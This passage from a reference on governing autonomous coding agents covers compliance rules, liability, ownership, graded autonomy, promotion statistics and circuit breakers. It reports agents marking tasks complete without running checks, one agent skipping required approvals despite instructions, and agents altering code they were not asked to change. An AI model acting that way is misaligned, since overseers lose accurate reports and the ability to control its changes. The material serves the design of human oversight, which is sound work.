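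The wording of SOC 2 can support both policies if each company describes its process accurately and follows it. Mirage has the stronger case in one respect, because its auditors accepted the rule and people regularly review what happened. Vercel tracks its revert rate, rollbacks and classifier accuracy each week, which can reveal a trend but might not reveal a single change that the agent should never have approved. Agreeing on a policy with auditors is not the same as passing an audit. For a Type 2 report, the more demanding kind of SOC 2 report, auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

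A weekly review also has practical limits. If changes merge at a steady rate, the average change has been in the codebase for three and a half days by the time of the review. That is soon enough to correct a misleading help page, but if a change exposed salaries, a clerk could have downloaded them on the first day.

Vercel's argument about documentation is only partly convincing, because a written assessment is better evidence than a bare approval but doesn't show that the change works. Vercel's claim about compliance frameworks is also too broad, because its process would meet SLSA's fourth level only if its agent qualified as a trusted robot.

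The card standard would raise different problems if either company used its policy for software that handles card payments. A review after release would not count, so Mirage's AI would have to look for vulnerabilities before release. Vercel's classifier only labels risk, so the company would need a security scanner or a similar tool. For the changes that people review, one approval might not be enough under either policy, because the standard also requires a manager's approval.

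### What EU law adds

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to assess each product's security risks, test and review its security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require a person to read the code. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act largely excludes services that customers reach only through a web browser, so it might cover the accounting company's desktop program but not its website.

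Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. Suppose an agent detects such an attack on Friday evening and nobody reads its message until Monday. If the company counts as aware from the moment of detection, it has missed the deadline. A company that leaves monitoring to agents would therefore be wise to make sure their alerts reach a person at any hour.

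The AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop them. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes software. If the accounting company sold a tool for ranking applicants, a person would have to be able to oversee the ranking, but this requirement wouldn't extend to approving each change to the tool's code. The company would still need written procedures for modifying the tool and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

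### Who pays?

An article from Stanford Law School argues that software no person has reviewed leaves gaps in liability, disclosure and contracts. If an access management product fails because of an error no human saw, responsibility could lie with the engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The article draws on principles for AI under which every output should be traceable to a responsible party, and it describes StrongDM's method as hard to reconcile with them.

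Even an honest disclosure may not help a customer judge the software. A seller could truthfully say that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and the score was high enough. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and buyers can rarely find out whether the agents that wrote the software and those that tested it share blind spots.

Contracts have hardly changed. Sellers still provide software "as is" and limit what they will pay if it fails, in the same language they used when engineers reviewed every line. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller might one day offer a warranty based on test coverage or satisfaction scores. It thinks this is unlikely for now because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

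The article seems right about contracts but goes too far in claiming that no regulatory framework addresses software made this way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't mention such software, but it covers it by treating software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. The manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by showing that an agent made the mistake, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

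A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't. A company that can't produce records of the tests and approvals behind a change may therefore lose a case it could have won.

Much of the Stanford argument still holds because the directive covers only some kinds of harm. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone or a business's financial losses. The employees whose salaries leaked might instead claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A business whose accounts were wrong for a month would depend largely on its contract with the accounting company, and that contract probably contains the old disclaimers.

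### Who owns a change that nobody merged?

Companies commonly hold whoever merges a change responsible for it. The Claude Code team follows this norm, and Vercel's engineers take responsibility for any pull request that carries their name. One person then has a reason to check the change, and colleagues know whom to call when it fails. The norm still works even if an agent wrote every line, as long as a person chose to merge the change.

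Under full delegation, no person decides to add a particular feature, such as an export button. The manager who turned on auto-merge may have left the company. The person who wrote the approval policy is a better candidate for accountability, but she decided only what kinds of change could merge, not whether the product needed the button. The engineer on call can repair a fault in the feature but may have had no say in the policy or the feature.

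A company could settle this by naming an owner for each part of the product before agents start merging there. It could follow the card standard, which counts as management anyone the company has formally made accountable for controlling releases, provided that person neither wrote nor reviewed the code. An owner of the accounting company's export features wouldn't need to read every change, but she would answer for the rules, the tests and the response when something went wrong. If agents also chose the features, someone would have to answer for those choices too, perhaps a product manager instead of an engineer.

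The owner may become merely someone to blame. A person can't reasonably answer for thousands of changes a day if she has no time to examine any of them and no power to slow them down. She would at least need the authority to stop merges in her area, tighten the policy and pay for better tests, without first proving that a particular change was faulty.

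## How can an agent's authority be extended and withdrawn in steps?

A company can extend an agent's authority one kind of task at a time as the agent builds a good record, and withdraw it when the record gets worse. This is called graded autonomy. It gives the owner of the export features options besides reading every change or stopping all merges. Researchers have published several schemes, but most are only proposals, and the ones that large companies already use cover routine work.

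### Five levels for coding agents

One of the most detailed schemes is in *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a design for recording what coding agents do and comparing it with what they report. An agent has to earn each level of authority separately for each class of task.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Suggest | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
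| 1. Assisted edit | Edit files | Approve the edits | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of work left unchecked |
| 2. Verified edit | Finish a task without approval at each step | Review only work that is unverified or failed a check | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, and no leaked passwords |
| 3. Multi-agent autonomy | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | A record of every hand-off, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
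| 4. Unattended delivery | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review the audit | Signed records of where each file came from, results on tasks with known answers, and a log that people can replay |

An agent drops a level automatically when a measure passes its limit, for example if a model upgrade makes the agent hand back unchecked work more often. People set the policy even at the top level, and no level covers choosing features.

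The two researchers, who work at Intel, have tested only the recording part, on 45 of Khan's own sessions with GitHub Copilot. In about 23% of the episodes where the agent edited code, no check ran after the last edit. Only 42% of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing had a check in between, far below the 95% proposed for level 3. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so even a failed test counts as evidence. These rates come from one developer's work and could differ greatly elsewhere. Nobody has tested the levels or the targets, and the software that would enforce them doesn't exist yet.

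### An agent that learns when to ask

Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla and colleagues designed after surveying engineers, decides how much authority it has for each action. It first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing production settings. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action from 0 to 1, using features such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused something similar. Actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead but appear in a list for later inspection, and Hedwig asks the developer about those below 0.20. Each answer changes future scores. A developer can also withdraw trust in one area, such as changes to an API, without withdrawing it in others.

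The evaluation covered 11 code changes in two small tasks, with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. A separate model decided which changes each developer would want to be asked about. Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which received the same preferences as written instructions.

| Developer | Questions needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
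| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked 2 times, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes when its instructions expressly told it to, which supports enforcing important rules outside the model. But each result comes from a single run, no real developer took part, and Hedwig began with a history of simulated decisions.

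The published weights also look reversed. By the paper's definition, learning from the cautious developer made a risky type of change count more towards automatic approval, and learning from the permissive one made it count less. This may be a slip in the description, but it is a good reason to inspect what such a system has learned. Hedwig also learns from approvals, so a tired developer who approves everything could teach it to stop asking for approval. It tracks how carefully the developer reviews changes, but the evaluation didn't test whether that helps.

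### Authority earned by type of task

Meta has a working system in which agents gain permission to merge code based on their record. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows "runbooks", which are preset instructions for one type of change, such as removing unused code. Before its changes can merge without human review, each runbook needs its own record of 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes.

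Every change still has to pass fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model. Runbooks with a strong record can merge changes from the safer half of the risk scale, while others can merge only from the safest fifth. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging, so a person can reject them. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

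Meta's system has merged 331,720 changes by people and agents. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Meta selected them for being safe, so the rates don't show that dropping human review was harmless. Meta also relaxed its risk threshold to admit the safest half of changes instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues report that this was not associated with worse safety, but they give only overall rates, so readers can't compare failures before and after the threshold moved.

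### When is human review worth its cost?

Human review is worth requiring when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a change contains a fault, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose *p* is 1%, *d* is 30% and *c* is $40. If a fault would cost $2,000, a review saves 0.01 × 0.30 × $2,000 = $6 on average, which doesn't justify spending $40. If a fault would cost $1,000,000, as a leak of many customers' payrolls might, the review saves $3,000 and is clearly worth it. The two sides balance at a loss of about $13,300.

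The value of *d* is hard to know because it depends on how many reviews people have to do. In Anthropic's trial of permission requests, people caught only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session. If *d* fell that low, the loss would have to exceed $80,000 to justify a review. Requiring more reviews can therefore make each one less valuable. A company can estimate *d* by planting faults, though real faults may be harder to spot.

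The loss is even harder to estimate, because a few changes may cause most of the harm and nobody knows in advance which ones. Suppose most changes in the low-risk tier could cost only $2,000, but a few, like the export button, could cost $1,000,000. If those few make up more than about one change in 88, the average loss passes $13,300 and reviewing the whole tier saves money. Few companies have had enough serious leaks to measure that proportion. It would be sensible to repeat the calculation with the highest plausible loss, and to require review if the answer changes.

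### How much evidence does a promotion need?

If an agent's changes fail at a rate *f*, the chance of *n* clean changes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that fewer than 0.1% of its changes fail, an agent needs about 3,000 clean changes, or 15 weeks at 200 a week. Vercel's 671 changes without a revert are well short of that. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that after ten clean approvals, a common rule of thumb, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Their company sells software that controls what agents may do.

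Requiring a perfect record can also hold back a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 changes without a failure. The company could instead allow one failure and require about 4,700 changes.

Taneja and Weber require 149 approvals in a row to show that an agent's failure rate is below 2%, and they reset the count to zero after each rejection. This lets an agent keep trying until it is lucky. An agent that fails 4% of the time would eventually pass, after about 11,000 approvals on average. A company that uses this rule should limit the number of attempts. If it tests many kinds of task, it should also expect some lucky promotions, up to five in every hundred even if none deserved to pass.

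The more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja (2026) acknowledge in *The Digital Apprentice*, is that the agent's record comes from work that people reviewed. If reviewers stopped the bad changes, the clean record is partly due to them, and promoting the agent removes their review. A low rate of corrections may also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends occasionally planting faults to check whether reviewers catch them.

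That earlier paper proposes promoting an agent only if people correct it rarely and less often than before, and a person has authorised the promotion. Taken literally, the formula would never promote an agent that people had never corrected, because its correction rate couldn't fall. A small pilot tested how the system scores and improves answers, but not the promotion rule.

An agent also shouldn't approve its own requests for more authority. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may ask for more authority, but it can't decide whether its evidence is good enough or raise its own limit.

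### When the record stops applying

An agent's track record applies to the model, instructions, tools and kind of work that produced it. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which tested open models such as Llama and Qwen, reports that no single measure reliably predicts which tasks a new version will do worse. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider.

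Old failures can disappear too. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer replayed four past failures on a newer model, and three didn't happen again even without the rules written to prevent them. Replaying past work is also cheap, since thirty test sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until it passes its checks again. This is safe but could be impractical. If the accounting company changed models every three months, an agent that needed 15 weeks to earn its authority would never get it. The company could instead keep the old model for work it is already trusted with, while the new one replays past changes, including those that failed, and then runs in shadow mode. If the provider withdraws the old model before the new one finishes these tests, the new one should start one level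 of authority below the old one.

An agent's record is weakened just as much as evidence when the agent moves to a different kind of task. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 clean changes, of which 2,900 corrected help pages and 100 affected payments. The 100 payment changes show only that its failure rate on payments is probably below 3%. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets routine dependency updates run unattended but requires people to approve the plan for any change to its login system.

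Agents may also fail in different ways on longer work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents series of requests that built on the same code. Every model's most common first failure was breaking something it hadn't been asked to change. An agent with a good record on separate changes may therefore do worse when it has to keep extending its own work.

### The controls in order of use

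Suppose the accounting company wants an agent to approve corrections to its help pages. It would begin in shadow mode, comparing the agent's decisions with those of its reviewers. Some disagreements will be the reviewers' mistakes, so somebody has to examine them. Planted faults are useful because the right answer is known in advance. cubic, which sells an AI code reviewer, suggests watching "a few real PRs" before allowing real approvals. A few PRs can reveal a badly written policy, but they are far too few to measure a failure rate.

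The company would then let the agent approve changes within a narrow scope. cubic lets customers list the folders where its agent may approve changes, and every file in the change has to be in one of them. A pull request that corrects a help page and also changes a server setting would still need a person's approval.

Once changes merge without review, people should audit a random sample of them. This is the best way to find out how the agent performs without a reviewer, but small samples detect only large problems. Suppose the agent merges 1,000 changes a month, 1% contain a fault, and auditors catch 30% of the faults in the changes they check. An audit of 50 changes would have only a 14% chance of finding a fault. If 20% of changes contained a fault, the same audit would find at least one 95% of the time. The company could also audit more of the riskier changes, but it should keep the random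 sample separate, because a sample of risky changes can't give the overall fault rate.

Limits on spending and the number of changes contain the damage until somebody notices a problem. If the agent can merge 50 changes a day and a fault takes four days to find, the company has at most 200 changes to check. A spending limit also stops an agent stuck in a loop of repairs. The company should set both limits before the agent's first real approval, even though the agent may not reach them until later.

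If failures still rise, a circuit breaker restores human approval, and the agent drops a level until it earns the higher one back. Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic but require a person to authorise each promotion. That seems right, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some reviewing time, while an unjustified promotion could cause a leak. Demotion also sends many changes back to reviewers, who may have other work by then. If they can't keep up, the company should slow the agents down, or people will start approving changes without reading them.

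### Setting a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker needs a threshold, and any threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Suppose an agent merges 200 changes a week without review and 1% of them normally fail, so the company expects two failures a week. The breaker counts failures each week and restores human approval if they reach the threshold. The table shows what would happen if the failure rate stayed at 1% or rose to 3%.

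| Failures in a week that trip the breaker | False alarms at 1% | Average delay after a rise to 3% | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Once every 7 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 7 |
| 6 | Once every 62 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 11 |
| 8 | Once every 19 years | 3.9 weeks | 24 |

A threshold of six looks best here. If each false alarm leads to a week of human reviews at $40 each, it costs $8,000. Raising the threshold from four to six avoids six or seven false alarms a year, saving about $52,000. It also allows about four more failures each time the agent actually gets worse, which cost about $8,000 in total if each costs $2,000. If a failure could cost $1,000,000, the company should choose a lower threshold or not let the agent merge such changes.

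The delays are accurate only if people discover each failure in the week the faulty change merges. If they take two weeks longer, the breaker trips two weeks later, after the agent has merged 400 more changes. Counting failures also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a salary leak, so a single serious incident should trip the breaker immediately.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure networking division uses breakers at two scales to withdraw authority from agents that repair network faults. An agent that fails too often at one type of fault loses authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Malik, who works in the division, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults by themselves, but doesn't publish the thresholds or say how often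 the breakers trip. The Claude Code team has no automatic breaker yet.

### Separate ladders for four decisions

An agent can deserve broad authority over one decision and none over another. People already trust AI more with some stages of the work than with others. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a Gearset executive describes a survey by the company in which trust in AI was 82% for building software and 58% for releasing it. The ladders below are this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested them as a set.

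| | Selecting | Scheduling | Merging | Releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: shadow mode | Ranks candidates while people choose | Drafts a schedule while people set it | Records which changes it would approve | Records when it would release or roll back |
| Step 2: narrow scope | Accepts repairs to features that plainly don't work | Orders small repairs within one week | Merges documentation and wording | Turns features on for staff |
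| Step 3: wider scope | Accepts small requests within a budget | Assigns agents and money up to a limit | Merges ordinary product changes | Releases to 5% of customers |
| Step 4: broad authority | Chooses features and removals within a written strategy | Schedules all work | Merges everything outside reserved areas | Releases to all customers |
| Evidence for moving up | Customers achieve more with the product | Fewer missed dependencies and less rework than with people's plans | Audits, incidents and reverts | Incidents and speed of rollback |
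| Usual wait for evidence | Months or years | Weeks | Days to months | Hours to weeks |

An agent's success at merging code is little reason to let it choose features. A clean merge record shows that the agent's changes rarely break the product, but a feature can work perfectly and still be useless. If the accounting company's agents filled the product with unwanted reminders, a circuit breaker that counts reverts would never trip.

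Feature selection also produces evidence slowly. If agents chose 40 features a year and every one turned out well, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 7.5% after the first year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 75 years. These figures assume that the choices are independent, but one mistaken belief about customers could spoil all 40.

The company could test an agent's choices more directly by leaving a new feature switched off for a random group of customers. After six months it could compare how long customers in each group take to finish their accounts. But a small company may have too few customers to detect a modest effect.

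Withdrawing the agents' authority to choose features also does less good. If they have already built 40 features on a mistaken belief, putting people back in charge stops them from building more, but the company still has to maintain those 40 or remove them from customers who rely on them.
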